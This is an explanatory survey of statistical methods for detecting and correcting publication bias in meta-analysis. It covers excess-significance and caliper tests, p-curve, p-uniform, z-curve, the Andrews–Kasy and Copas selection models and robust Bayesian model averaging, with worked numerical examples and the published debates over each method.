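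Simonsohn's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a significant test shows some bias, but the bias may be trivial. Suppose 100 studies each have 97% power and all 100 are significant. The probability of this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 0.047, so the set fails the test, even though only about three nonsignificant results seem to be missing. Jelte Wicherts and Marjan Bakker had applied the test, along with Egger's, to a random sample of psychological meta-analyses and found problems in about half. But in *The Greg Francis critiques* (2012), a mailing-list discussion that Simonsohn started, Wicherts agreed that the excess-significance test indicates a problem without showing how severe it is.

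Francis answered that a reader cannot tell whether the bias is small. In Simonsohn's example, about five studies are missing if the true effect is slightly smaller than reported, and about 103 if it is half as large. This supports caution about the reported effect, but it also means that the test cannot distinguish a nearly complete literature from one that is half hidden. The test result doesn't justify discarding both, which is a policy about how to treat biased evidence. In Replication Index's *The Irony of Testing for Bias with the Same Tools That Created* (2026), Schimmack criticises bias tests in general on these grounds, since harmless selection can give a significant result in a large literature, while severe selection can easily go undetected in a small one.

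Richard Morey, another critic, argued that bias is a property of the process that produces papers, so testing individual papers addresses the wrong question. For example, people who try to write random sequences of 0s and 1s alternate too often, but a particular sequence from this biased process may still contain about as many alternations as expected by chance. Francis replied that knowing a field is biased does little to help scientists decide which findings to believe.

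Morey also pointed out that the test assumes the number of experiments was fixed in advance. A team might instead keep running experiments until one fails, and then publish them all. If it publishes five, four succeeded and one failed. With 40% power, the test gives a probability of 0.087 for at least four successes in five, so the paper fails the test although the team hid nothing. Francis answered that such errors would be very rare. Under this stopping rule, a team with 40% power would get four successes before its first failure only 2.6% of the time.

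The estimated probability is also imprecise when a paper contains few experiments. For a paper by Paul Piff and colleagues with seven experiments, Francis's best estimate was 0.02, but his 95% confidence interval ran from 0.00006 to 0.107, just above the cutoff.

Removing the papers that fail the test does not necessarily correct the average effect. Joachim Vandekerckhove and colleagues simulated a literature in which every paper was selectively reported. Dropping the papers that failed left the combined effect as inflated as before, and a stricter cutoff increased the inflation. Papers with exaggerated effects appear to have high power, so they are the most likely to pass. Francis said he had never intended the test as a correction, and in his simulations, filtering helped when some of the papers were unbiased.

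### Counting results on either side of the threshold

All of these tests depend on an estimate of power, but the caliper test, which the political scientists Alan Gerber and Neil Malhotra introduced in 2008, does not. It compares the number of z-statistics just above 1.96 with the number in an equally wide band just below. Chance error in the z-statistics smooths out any jumps in the distribution of true effects, so without selection, two sufficiently narrow bands should contain about the same number of results, whatever that distribution is.

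The analyst then calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. In the earlier example of 100 studies with half of the nonsignificant results withheld, about four results fell just below the threshold and eight just above. A coin would give eight or more heads in 12 tosses about 19% of the time. In a literature ten times as large, the counts would be about 40 and 80, and a coin would give 80 or more heads in 120 tosses about 0.02% of the time.

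Narrow bands contain few results, but the counts in wide bands can differ for reasons unrelated to selection. Suppose a treatment has no effect and the bands extend 20% either side of 1.96, from 1.57 to 2.35. Without selection, the lower band would contain about twice as many results as the upper, because large z-statistics are rarer. If researchers withheld half of the nonsignificant results, the two counts would be about equal and the test would miss the selection. When power is very high, the upper band contains more results even without selection, so wide bands can give a false alarm.

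Rounding causes problems because the test depends on small differences in the z-statistic. Many papers report an estimate and its standard error to two decimal places, and the analyst has to calculate the z-statistic from them. An estimate of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.0104 has a z-statistic of 1.92, which is not significant, but the rounded figures, 0.02 and 0.01, give 2.00. Results therefore pile up at exactly 2.00, which looks like selection for significance. The test cannot use papers that report only "p < .05" or "not significant", because the analyst cannot place their results within the bands.

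The size of the jump at the threshold does not show how many results are missing. If researchers withheld only the eight near misses between 1.76 and 1.96 from the earlier example of 100 studies with 50% power and a true effect of 0.30, the caliper test would find none below the threshold and eight above. This is the largest possible imbalance, yet the average reported effect would remain 0.30. If they instead withheld every result with a z-statistic below 1.5, about 32 studies would be missing and the average reported effect would rise to 0.38, but a caliper test with narrow bands would not detect this because there would be no jump at 1.96.

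## What can be inferred from the significant results alone?

The tests described so far use whatever nonsignificant results researchers chose to report. Another family of methods uses only the significant results. Researchers may withhold most nonsignificant results, but they rarely have a reason to hide a significant one, or to publish p = .01 more readily than p = .03. If researchers and journals treat all significant results alike, the published ones are a representative sample of all the significant results in the field. The shape of their distribution then depends on the studies that produced them, regardless of how many nonsignificant results are missing.

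### The p-curve

The p-curve is the distribution of the p-values below .05 in a set of studies (Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, 2014, *P-curve*). If a treatment has no effect, a p-value has a 1% chance of falling below .01, a 2% chance of falling below .02, and so on. The p-curve is therefore flat, and a fifth of the significant p-values lie between .04 and .05. If the treatment works, p-values near zero are more common than those just below .05, so the curve is right-skewed, with its long tail on the right.

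| Power of the studies | Share of significant p-values below .01 | Share between .04 and .05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no effect) | 20% | 20% |
| 33% | 44% | 10% |
| 50% | 54% | 7% |
| 80% | 74% | 3% |

A flat p-curve is what we would expect if every result were a false positive that researchers had selected for significance. The right-skew test checks whether the p-values are too small for that explanation. Suppose four studies have p-values of .001, .01, .02 and .03. In the version that Simonsohn's team introduced in 2015, the test works as follows:

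1. Divide each p-value by .05. This gives the probability of a result at least that strong among significant results, if there is no effect.
2. Convert each of these probabilities into the z-statistic that has that probability above it.
3. Add the z-statistics, divide by the square root of the number of studies, and convert the result back into a p-value. This is Stouffer's method, the same one Rosenthal used for combining studies.

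| p-value | Divided by .05 | z-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| .001 | .02 | 2.05 |
| .01 | .20 | 0.84 |
| .02 | .40 | 0.25 |
| .03 | .60 | −0.25 |

The z-statistics add up to 2.90. Dividing by √4 gives 1.45, which corresponds to a p-value of about .07, so the test does not rule out selection as the whole explanation. Combining the four original results without allowing for selection would have given a z-statistic of 5.2, which is very strong evidence of an effect. The right-skew test gives a weaker result because it depends only on how far each result lies past the significance threshold.

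A significant right-skew test shows that selection alone is an unlikely explanation for the results, but not whether any results are missing. In the earlier example of 100 studies with 50% power, researchers could withhold all 50 nonsignificant results and the p-curve would still be strongly right-skewed, even though the average reported effect would be well above the true one. If researchers ran 400 studies of a treatment with no effect and published every one, about 20 would be significant and their p-curve would be flat, although nothing was missing. For this reason, Replication Index's *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026) calls the subtitle of Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons's paper, "A Key to The File Drawer", potentially confusing.

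The test also rejects only the possibility that every effect is zero. A few studies of real effects can make a p-curve right-skewed even if most of the other results are false positives. Simonsohn and colleagues say that a right-skewed set has "evidential value", but some studies in the set may have none.

P-hacking can produce right skew too. Researchers who stop at the first significant analysis tend to report p-values close to .05. But if they instead run 20 independent analyses of a treatment that has no effect and report only the smallest p-value, 28% of the significant p-values would be below .01 and only 13% between .04 and .05. Rolf Ulrich and Jeff Miller raised this problem in 2015. Edgar Erdfelder and Daniel Heck, in *Detecting Evidential Value and p-Hacking With the p-Curve Tool*, review the conditions under which null effects give right-skewed curves. They also question the common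 view that a pile-up near .05 is a sign of p-hacking.

In reply to Ulrich and Miller, Simonsohn's team added the half p-curve, which uses only p-values below .025 and divides them by .025. Reporting the best of 20 analyses skews this curve less than the full one, with 24% of the p-values in the lowest fifth of the range. Under the revised rule, a set of results has evidential value if the half p-curve test gives p < .05, or if the full and half tests both give p < .10. In the four-study example, the half test uses three of the results and gives p = .25, so the set meets neither condition.

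### Estimating the effect from significant results

The same reasoning can give an estimate of the effect. Larry Hedges worked out a version in 1984 for studies that all measure one true effect and appear in print only if they are significant. In 2014 Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons published an effect-size version of p-curve, and in 2015 Marcel van Assen, Robbie van Aert and Jelte Wicherts published a similar method called p-uniform. P-uniform tries out different values for the true effect. For each one, it calculates how likely each study was to get a result at least as large as the one it reported, given that the result was significant:

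probability = P(estimate ≥ reported estimate) / P(estimate ≥ significance threshold)

At the correct effect size, these probabilities should be evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the assumed effect size is too low, the reported estimates look surprisingly large and the probabilities bunch near 0. If it is too high, they bunch near 1. P-uniform's estimate is the effect size that spreads them most evenly.

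The table below shows why such estimates are imprecise. It gives the average significant estimate for different true effects in studies with 85 people per group.

| True effect | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 |

An average significant estimate of 0.42 implies a true effect of 0.30, so the correction works when there are many studies. But the averages for true effects of 0 and 0.20 differ by only 0.03, and with ten significant results chance would typically shift the average by about 0.02. P-uniform therefore needs many significant results to distinguish a small effect from no effect. If the p-values cluster just under .05, the estimate can even be negative.

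P-uniform also assumes that all the studies have the same true effect. Suppose half the studies test treatments that do nothing and half test treatments with an effect of 0.60. The average true effect is 0.30, but nearly all the significant results come from the treatments that work, so p-uniform would give an estimate close to 0.60. This may be a reasonable estimate for the studies that reached significance, but it is far too high for the field.

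Van Aert and van Assen's later method, p-uniform*, estimates the variation between true effects as well as their average. It also uses the nonsignificant results that researchers reported. It compares each significant estimate with what significant studies should find, and each nonsignificant estimate with what nonsignificant studies should find, so the ratio of significant to nonsignificant results does not affect the answer. In the 100-study example, the significant estimates average 0.42 and the nonsignificant ones 0.18. A true effect of 0.30 would produce both averages, whether researchers withheld half of the nonsignificant results or nine-tenths of them. The method assumes that all results within a group are equally likely to be reported, so it fails if, for example, researchers withhold results near zero but publish those that narrowly miss significance.

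### Four objections to p-curve

In 2025, Richard Morey and Clintin Davis-Stober published a mathematical critique of p-curve, *On the poor statistical properties of the P-curve meta-analytic procedure*, in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. Morey also summarised it on Andrew Gelman's blog. In *P-curve works in practice*, Simonsohn (2025) accepted that p-curve can have all four of the properties they objected to, but disputed whether these matter in realistic use.

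One objection is that the right-skew test is inadmissible, meaning that another test has at least as much power in every situation and more in some. The problem arose because Simonsohn's team switched in 2015 from Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the probabilities, to Stouffer's. Simonsohn reports that when the team reran its earlier simulations, the largest loss of power was 2%. He defends the switch because Stouffer's method gives less weight to a single extreme result, which may come from error or fraud.

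| Five p-values | Stouffer's method | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|
| All .01 | .03 | .097 |
| One .000001, four .045 | .68 | .012 |

Simonsohn's preference seems reasonable for a test meant to judge a whole set of studies. In the second row, four of the five results are the kind that selection produces, yet Fisher's method would still indicate that the set has evidential value because of the fifth.

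A separate objection is that Stouffer's method is much more sensitive to results at the other end, just under .05. As a p-value approaches .05, the probability in the first step approaches 1 and the z-statistic heads towards minus infinity. Adding a sixth result of .04988 to the five results of .01 raises the test's p-value from .03 to .29. Simonsohn simulated sets of ten significant studies with between 35% and 80% power and found that adding a result of .04988 to each set reduced the test's power by between 0.1% and 5%. He calculated that a study with 35% power has only about a 1 in 2,500 chance of a p-value that close to the threshold. The p-curve app, an online calculator that his team provides, shows how the result changes as the user drops the largest p-values. This answers the objection well for analysts who look at the diagnostic, because they would see that one study had overturned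 the conclusion.

Simonsohn has a less convincing answer to the objection that stronger evidence can weaken the conclusion. Suppose three studies have p-values of .005 and a fourth has .026. The full test gives p = .03, and the half test, which includes only p-values below .025, gives p = .07. Both are below .10, so the set counts as having evidential value. If the fourth study's p-value were .024, its evidence would be slightly stronger, but the half test would now include it as one of the weakest results it can contain. The half test's p-value would rise to .35, and the set would no longer count as having evidential value.

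To measure how often this happens, Simonsohn lowered every p-value in his simulated sets by .001 and reran the test. The combined result got weaker in 0.2% to 2.8% of the simulations. Because he strengthened all the studies at once, gains in the others could offset the loss from one that crossed the .025 line. The problem could be more common when analysts compare two versions of a data set that differ in a single study.

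The last objection concerns the app's estimate of the studies' average power. The estimate is the single level of power at which the significant p-values are, on balance, neither too small nor too large. Morey and Davis-Stober proved that when power varies between studies, this estimate generally does not converge to the true average as the number of studies grows. Suppose half of a set of significant results come from treatments that do nothing and half from studies with 98% power. Their average power is about 51%, but the app's method gives about 77%.

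Simonsohn notes that his team found a similar bias in one of nine simulations it published in 2018. In others where power varied widely, the estimate was off by about 1%. He blames outliers with 99% power or more rather than variation in general, since a simulation with similar variation but no outliers did not have this problem. This narrows the objection but does not remove it, because collections of studies on different questions often include a few with very high power, and an analyst who sees only the significant results cannot be sure how many of the rest are null.

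Gelman agreed with Morey and Davis-Stober on the statistics but thought p-curve was still useful as a display. In his view, people can learn from comparing a histogram of p-values with the one full reporting should produce, but should not treat a formal test on it as decisive. Davis-Stober went further, suggesting that such methods may be a conceptual dead end because they try to model data whose origin nobody knows.

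Schimmack, who helped develop the rival method z-curve, agrees with the critics about the power estimate. In Replication Index's *Review of “On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure”*, he accepts the flaws in the 2015 tests. He argues that the original version, based on logarithms, can still validly reject the idea that all the effects are zero. His main complaint is that the critique omits z-curve, which he says had already solved the problem of varying power. Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026) concludes that none of the objections applies to z-curve. Schimmack wrote the review with ChatGPT and asked Claude to make the comparison, so neither is an independent assessment. The objections about near-threshold results and the half p-curve concern features that z-curve lacks, but z-curve has its own problems.

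### Z-curve

Jerry Brunner and Schimmack published z-curve in 2020, and František Bartoš and Schimmack extended it in 2022. It allows for varying power by treating the significant results as a mixture of studies from several groups. The method works as follows:

1. Convert every result to a z-statistic and ignore its sign. Keep those above 1.96, and treat any above 6 as coming from studies with almost 100% power.
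2. Assume that the true effects are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 standard errors, which correspond to power of 5%, 17%, 52%, 85%, 98% and almost 100% for the last two.
3. Find the share of each group that best reproduces the distribution of the z-statistics between 1.96 and 6.
4. Use these shares to calculate the average power of the significant studies and to work out how many studies must have been run to produce them.

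The average power of the significant studies is called the expected replication rate, because it is the share that would be significant again if researchers repeated each study exactly. The expected discovery rate is the share of all studies, published or not, that would be significant. The two rates can be very different. Replication Index's *Z-Curve is Doing Just Fine* (2026) gives an example in which six groups each produce the same number of significant results.

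| True effect in standard errors | Power | Studies run for each significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20.0 |
| 1 | 17% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 52% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 85% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 1.0 |

The average of the six power figures is 59%, which is the expected replication rate. But we should expect to need 31 studies to get one significant result from each group, and 25 of them would be nonsignificant, so the expected discovery rate is 6/31, or 19%. If 60% of the reported results are significant, this observed discovery rate is far above the expected 19%, and z-curve's users infer that researchers withheld many nonsignificant results. Simulations can estimate how often this comparison detects selection.

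Most of the 31 studies come from the first group, which contributes only one of the six significant results. The expected discovery rate therefore depends heavily on what share of the significant results come from treatments with no effect, and these results are hard to recognise. The next table varies this share and keeps the other five groups equal.

| Share of significant results from treatments with no effect | Expected replication rate | Expected discovery rate | Nonsignificant results for every 100 significant ones |
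|---|---|---|---|
| One in 6 | 59% | 19% | 417 |
| One in 12 | 65% | 27% | 269 |
| None | 70% | 45% | 120 |

The expected replication rate changes by 11 percentage points, but the estimated number of nonsignificant results more than triples. Z-curve can therefore give a fairly stable estimate of how reliable the published findings are. Estimating how many results are missing is less stable because it requires extrapolating from z-scores above 1.96 to those below it, so small errors in the fit produce large errors in the estimate.

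### When the intervals are too narrow

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, a rate called its coverage. Z-curve computes its intervals with the bootstrap, which generates many new data sets, refits the model to each one and uses the spread of the estimates. The software then widens the interval for the expected discovery rate by five percentage points at each end.

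Erik van Zwet (2026) tested z-curve's intervals on simulated data in *Concerns about the z-curve method*. In each of 100 simulations, he drew 100 studies, of which a quarter on average had no effect and the rest had 98% power. The intervals for the expected replication rate always contained the true value, but those for the expected discovery rate did so only 65% of the time. In 40 of the simulations, z-curve missed the group with no effect. Only about one in 80 studies is a significant false positive, so more than a quarter of such samples contain none. When z-curve misses the group, it estimates an expected discovery rate near 98%, although the true figure is 75%.

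Schimmack objected that this mixture is unrealistic because z-statistics become steadily rarer above 1.96 in most literatures but more common in van Zwet's example. In *Once more about the z-curve method*, van Zwet (2026) then tried a mixture in which half the studies had no effect and the rest had low to moderate power, or high power in a few cases. The coverage was 89%, and the average estimate of the expected discovery rate was 35% when the true figure was 25%. He traced the problem to the bootstrap. If z-curve estimates that no studies have zero effect, the data sets that the bootstrap generates will contain none either, so refitting them will usually give the same estimate. The interval for the share of studies with zero effect can then collapse to exactly zero, even though the data barely constrain that share.

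This second simulation had only about 25 significant results in each set. When a commenter on the blog tripled that number, coverage rose to about 95%, and Schimmack got 95% with 500 significant results. Bartoš said that he had not expected people to apply z-curve to small meta-analyses, and the software now gives a warning if there are fewer than 300 significant results. Schimmack thinks the warning is unnecessary and puts the minimum at about 50. Replication Index's *Concerns About Z-Curve* (2026) correctly stresses that van Zwet's simulations show no problem with the expected replication rate, but the expected discovery rate is the figure relevant to missing results.

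Even a large sample does not guarantee reliable intervals. In *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, Chen, Guan and colleagues, including van Zwet (2026), simulated 10,000 studies at a time, which left thousands of significant results. The true effects fitted z-curve's assumptions exactly, but its 95% intervals for the height of the z-statistic distribution at each point fell short of their stated coverage, particularly below 1.96, where z-curve has no data. Part of the shortfall arose because the fitting procedure often stops before it reaches the best answer, and a better procedure improved the coverage. When they ran van Zwet's first mixture at this scale, the intervals fell short above the threshold as well. These results concern the fitted curve rather than the expected discovery rate, so they do not contradict Schimmack's runs.

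Chen and colleagues propose wider intervals that allow for the worst bias consistent with their assumptions and that had at least about 95% coverage in their simulations. Like p-curve and z-curve, the intervals still require all results above the cutoff to be equally likely to be reported. Chen and colleagues used only z-statistics above 2.1 to avoid results that researchers had nudged just past 1.96. The higher threshold does not help if researchers run 20 analyses and report the largest z-statistic.

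They applied their method to 23,551 results from Cochrane reviews, where publication bias seems to be limited. Using all the results, they estimated that between 10.1% and 11.4% of the trials had at least 80% power. Using only the 6,119 results above the cutoff widened the range to between 6.7% and 12.5%. Some of this widening came from having fewer results and the rest from extrapolation.

Their largest data set contains 326,060 z-statistics from the abstracts of medical papers. They used it to interpret a trial in which a treatment to remove antibiotic-resistant bacteria from patients' bodies reduced infections, with a p-value of .03. Making almost no assumptions about the true effects, they estimated that an exact repeat of the trial would have between a 29% and a 38% chance of another significant result in the same direction. With the same data and assumptions, they could estimate much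 less precisely the share of all studies, including those that never reached an abstract, that had at least 80% power, with a range from 4.7% to 20.9%.

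## Can the chance that a result was reported be estimated?

Selection models estimate both the true effects and how often researchers report nonsignificant results, so they can give a corrected average and a measure of how strongly the literature favours significant results. P-curve and z-curve ignore nonsignificant results, and p-uniform* uses them without estimating this reporting rate.

### The likelihood of a reported result

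Suppose a study's true effect is ω standard errors. Its z-statistic then follows a normal curve centred on ω, whose height at any value *z* is φ(*z* − ω). The selection weight, *p*(*z*), is the chance that a result of *z* gets reported. Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, combine the two to get the likelihood of a reported result:

likelihood of *z* = *p*(*z*) × φ(*z* − ω) / average of *p* over all the results the study could have had

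The denominator is the chance that a study with this true effect gets reported. In the earlier example of 100 studies with 50% power, ω is 1.96 and researchers report every significant result but only half of the others, so the denominator is 0.75. Before selection, the curve's height is 0.36 at z-statistics of both 1.50 and 2.42, because they are the same distance from 1.96. After selection, the height is 0.36 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.24 at 1.50 and 0.36 / 0.75 = 0.48 at 2.42.

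The denominator corrects the estimate. Under the same selection, the average weight is about 0.53 for a study with no true effect and 0.93 for one with a true effect of three standard errors. Dividing by these averages makes a small true effect a more plausible explanation of a significant result than it would be if researchers reported everything.

Multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the likelihood. Weights of 1 and 0.5 produce the same pattern of reported results as weights of 0.2 and 0.1, so analysts set the weight for significant results to 1 and estimate the others relative to it. These relative weights are enough to correct the effect estimate, but analysts cannot use them to count the missing studies unless they assume that researchers reported every significant result.

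If the weights are known, an analyst can correct a single study. Andrews and Kasy's estimate is the true effect for which a reported result would be equally likely to fall above or below the one observed. If researchers reported nonsignificant results a tenth as often as significant ones, the gambling trial with a z-statistic of 2.13 would have a corrected z-statistic of about 0.97, and its effect would fall from 0.587 to about 0.27. A z-statistic of 5 would hardly change.

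### From one rule to a step function

The earliest of these models used assumed weights instead of estimating them. Hedges (1984), in *Estimation of Effect Size under Nonrandom Sampling*, assumed that readers see only significant results, so all other results have a weight of zero. Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988), in *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, let the weights depend on an unknown parameter and recommended trying several families of weight function to see how much the conclusion changed.

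Slides by Viechtbauer (2020) apply such a model to ten studies, four with significant results and six without. The model estimates an effect of 0.02, close to zero, and a weight of 0.08 for nonsignificant results. These estimates are consistent with each other. If the treatment does nothing, 5% of studies reach significance by chance, so four significant results would imply about 80 studies, 76 of them nonsignificant. The six reported are 8% of those 76. The 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from 0 to 0.18, which corresponds to anywhere from about 30 nonsignificant studies to an unlimited number.

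In 1992 Hedges added selection to a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows true effects to vary between studies. His weight function is a series of steps. The analyst divides p-values into intervals, such as below .05, .05 to .10 and above .10, and the model estimates one weight for each. Jack Vevea and Hedges extended this in 1995 to let the average effect depend on characteristics of the studies. In *Estimating Effect Size Under Publication Bias* (1996), Hedges and Vevea investigated a version that includes a significance test for selection and uses one-tailed p-values, so a significant result in the unwanted direction counts as unfavourable.

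Each additional step requires more data, so the most common version has a single step and three parameters: the average effect, the heterogeneity and the weight for results that are not significant in the favoured direction. Even this model needs some such results. Van Aert and Niemeyer advise against using it when selection is so extreme that only significant studies are available, and warn that the fitting procedure may not converge with few studies.

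### Telling selection from high power

If studies have 50% power and nonsignificant results are half as likely to be reported as significant ones (a weight of 0.5), two-thirds of the reported results are significant. Studies with 67% power and no selection give the same share. An analyst can't distinguish the two cases from this share alone, but the distributions of their z-statistics differ slightly.

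| z-statistic | 50% power, half of nonsignificant results withheld | 67% power, everything reported |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.76 | 28% | 26% |
| 1.76 to 1.96 | 5% | 7% |
| 1.96 to 2.16 | 11% | 8% |
| Above 2.16 | 56% | 59% |

The share of results doubles as the z-statistic crosses 1.96 in the selected literature, but barely changes in the other. The difference is small in absolute terms. If all the studies had the same size and true effect, an analyst would need about 180 reported results for an 80% chance of detecting the selection.

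Studies of different sizes add information. Suppose trials of one treatment have 25, 85 or 200 people per group. The next table compares a true effect of 0.30, with half of the nonsignificant results withheld, to a true effect of 0.37 with everything reported. Both scenarios give the same share of significant results among the reported medium-sized trials.

| People per group | Share significant, with selection | Share significant, without | Average effect, with selection | Average effect, without |
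|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 25% | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 85 | 67% | 67% | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 92% | 96% | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The large trials show that the true effect is close to 0.30, and the small trials report more significant results than expected at that effect size. Like Egger's regression and trim-and-fill, selection models that use study size assume that a study's true effect is unrelated to its standard error, and they can give misleading results if the two are related.

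Andrews and Kasy proved that, under this assumption, the reported estimates and standard errors determine the relative weights for any shape of weight function, provided the standard errors vary continuously. The proof supposes unlimited data, and for their own data sets, the largest of which had 1,000 estimates, they used step functions. The jump at 1.96 does not depend on the assumption about study size, but it shows only how much the weight changes at that point. Extending the result to z-statistics of 0.5 or 1 requires assuming that the weight is constant between steps.

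### Using replications to estimate the weights

Repeating the published studies is another way to estimate the weights, and it requires no assumption about study size. Suppose researchers repeat each of the 100 studies with 50% power, using the same number of participants. On average, 25 pairs will have a significant original and a nonsignificant replication, and 25 will have the reverse. If researchers withheld half of the nonsignificant originals, only 12 or 13 pairs of the second kind remain. Dividing the second count by the first gives the weight, about 0.5. Andrews and Kasy extended this argument to replications that differ in size from the originals. The method requires that researchers report replications whatever they find, which is plausible for projects that commit to repeating a whole set of papers.

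They applied both approaches to replications of 18 laboratory experiments in economics and 73 psychology studies. They also applied the second approach to 1,000 estimates from 37 studies of how minimum wages affect employment. The weights below are relative to significant results, with standard errors in brackets. For the minimum wage, they are relative to significant results showing that it reduces employment.

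| Literature | Kind of result | Weight, using replications | Weight, using original studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics experiments | Not significant | 0.029 (0.028) | 0.038 (0.051) |
| Psychology experiments | z below 1.64 | 0.009 (0.005) | 0.017 (0.009) |
| Psychology experiments | z from 1.64 to 1.96 | 0.205 (0.087) | 0.306 (0.135) |
| Minimum wage | Not significant, negative effect on employment | – | 0.323 (0.094) |
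| Minimum wage | Not significant, positive effect on employment | – | 0.270 (0.111) |

In economics, significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be reported as nonsignificant ones. In psychology, they were more than 100 times as likely to be reported as results with a z-statistic below 1.64. Correcting for this changes many conclusions. The number of confidence intervals that included zero rose from 2 of 18 to 12 in economics, and from 11 of 73 to 45 in psychology.

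The economics replicators chose the most important significant finding from each paper, so these weights measure the chance that a result was published and then chosen for replication. They are not the chance that a journal publishes a null result, as Andrews and Kasy acknowledge. Franco and colleagues, who could see the unpublished studies, found that a null result was about a third as likely as a strong one to reach a journal. That ratio is much closer to the minimum-wage estimate.

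The weights are also sensitive to the model. In the economics data, there were only four times as many results just above 1.96 as just below, so much of the 30-fold estimate comes from results further from the threshold. In the minimum-wage data, the estimated weight for significant positive effects on employment was 0.70. It fell to 0.23 when Andrews and Kasy assumed that true effects follow a normal distribution, and rose to 1.17 under a method that makes no assumption about their distribution. Andrews and Kasy could not rule out that researchers select on significance regardless of direction. The corrected estimate of the average effect was 0.018, less than half the uncorrected 0.041.

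P-hacking can undermine the basic formula. If researchers run two analyses and report the more significant one, the chance that they report the first depends on the result of the second, and therefore on the true effect. A weight that depends only on the reported z-statistic cannot capture this dependence. Andrews and Kasy show that replication data can still support a correction, and they provide tests for this problem.

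### The Copas model

Step functions assume that researchers and journals respond to p-values. John Copas and his colleagues developed a different model in the late 1990s, in which the chance of publication depends on study size and on the result, without any threshold. It assigns each study an unobserved score:

score = γ₀ + γ₁ / standard error + δ

Researchers publish the study if its score is above zero. The constant γ₀ sets the overall rate of publication, and a positive γ₁ makes large studies more likely to be published. The last term, δ, is random, with a standard deviation of 1. The bias comes from its correlation, ρ, with the chance error in the study's estimate. If ρ is positive, studies that happened to overestimate the effect are more likely to be published.

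Suppose γ₀ is −1, γ₁ is 0.3 and ρ is 0.8. Studies with a standard error of 0.15 have an 84% chance of publication, and the published ones overstate the effect by about 0.03 on average. Studies with a standard error of 0.30 have a 50% chance, and the published ones overstate it by about 0.19. The funnel plot would be asymmetric, but the distribution of z-statistics would have no jump at 1.96.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical likelihood meta analysis with publication bias correction under Copas-like selection model*, prove that the data can determine all the parameters if ρ is not zero. If ρ is zero, published estimates don't differ from unpublished ones, so they contain no information about how many studies are missing. Even when ρ is not zero, the fitting procedure often fails to converge, probably because the reported results contain little information about the parameters.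 Estimates of the number of missing studies are particularly affected. Li and colleagues note that the usual confidence interval for the total number of studies can include totals smaller than the number already published. Their own intervals avoid this, but depend on the assumption that publication bias exists.

Copas and his colleagues often used the model for sensitivity analysis, fixing γ₀ and γ₁ at a range of plausible values and recording how the corrected effect changed. James Carpenter and colleagues tried the model on 157 medical meta-analyses in 2009 and concluded that it gave a useful summary in 80% of them. Social scientists have given the model much less attention than medical researchers have, according to the online explainer *Copas selection models*.

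### Averaging over models and checking the fit

Analysts rarely know whether a step function, a regression on standard errors or no correction suits their data. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) therefore fits many models and averages their estimates. By default it fits 36 models, one for each combination of nine options for bias (none, six step functions, PET and PEESE), two for the effect (present or absent) and two for heterogeneity (present or absent). Each model starts with a prior probability, which rises or falls according to how well the model predicts the data. The updated probabilities are the weights in the average. The Bayes factor is the ratio of how well two models, or two groups of models, predict the data.

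Bartoš and Schimmack (2025), in *Z-Curve Plot*, tested RoBMA and simpler models on a simulated literature. They generated 300 studies with an average effect of 0.30 and some heterogeneity, then removed half of those that were negative or nonsignificant, leaving 182. Egger's test did not detect this selection (p = .21).

| Model | Estimated effect | Bayes factor in favour of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random effects, no correction | 0.36 | – |
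| PET | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Three-parameter selection model | 0.31 | 23 |
| RoBMA | 0.31 | 6.5 |

The three-parameter model did well because its assumptions matched the way Bartoš and Schimmack had removed the studies. RoBMA's Bayes factor of 6.5 would raise the probability of bias from 50% to about 87%. The factor is lower than 23 partly because RoBMA also gives weight to bias models that fit these data poorly.

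Bartoš and Schimmack's z-curve plot, or z-plot, shows whether any of the fitted models describes the data. It is a histogram of the reported z-statistics, with bar edges at the significance thresholds and at zero, overlaid with the distribution that each model predicts. If a model ignores selection, its curve will be too high just below a threshold and too low just above it. Differences between small and large studies can make a funnel plot lean, but they are unlikely to cause a sudden jump at 1.96.

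They applied the plot to 37 trials of social comparison, which tries to change people's behaviour by showing them how they compare with others. The original meta-analysis estimated an effect of 0.17, and its Egger's test was not significant (p = .64). The three-parameter model also seemed to show no bias, as it predicted the data 3.3 times worse than a model without selection. But RoBMA's bias models together predicted the data 440 times better than its models without bias. The z-plot showed a drop at zero instead of 1.96, so researchers seemed to be withholding negative results whether or not they were significant. RoBMA could detect this because some of its models have a step at zero, which the three-parameter model lacks.

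RoBMA's corrected estimate was −0.008, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.06. The plot showed a surplus of marginally significant results that none of the models reproduced, which could be a sign of p-hacking. RoBMA describes these data better than the alternatives, but its estimate still depends on models that miss this surplus. Even a good fit would not show that a model's weights are correct, since models with different weights at low z-statistics can produce similar histograms when few results are reported there. RoBMA can also do worse than no correction when researchers p-hack.

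*Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) adjusts more than 68,000 meta-analyses for bias and compares fields by the median probability that an effect exists.

| Field | Probability of an effect, unadjusted | Probability of an effect, adjusted | Estimated bias (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 99.9% | 29.7% | 0.15 |
| Environmental sciences | 99.8% | 70.7% | 0.33 |
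| Psychology | 98.9% | 55.7% | 0.13 |
| Medicine | 38.0% | 29.7% | 0.13 |

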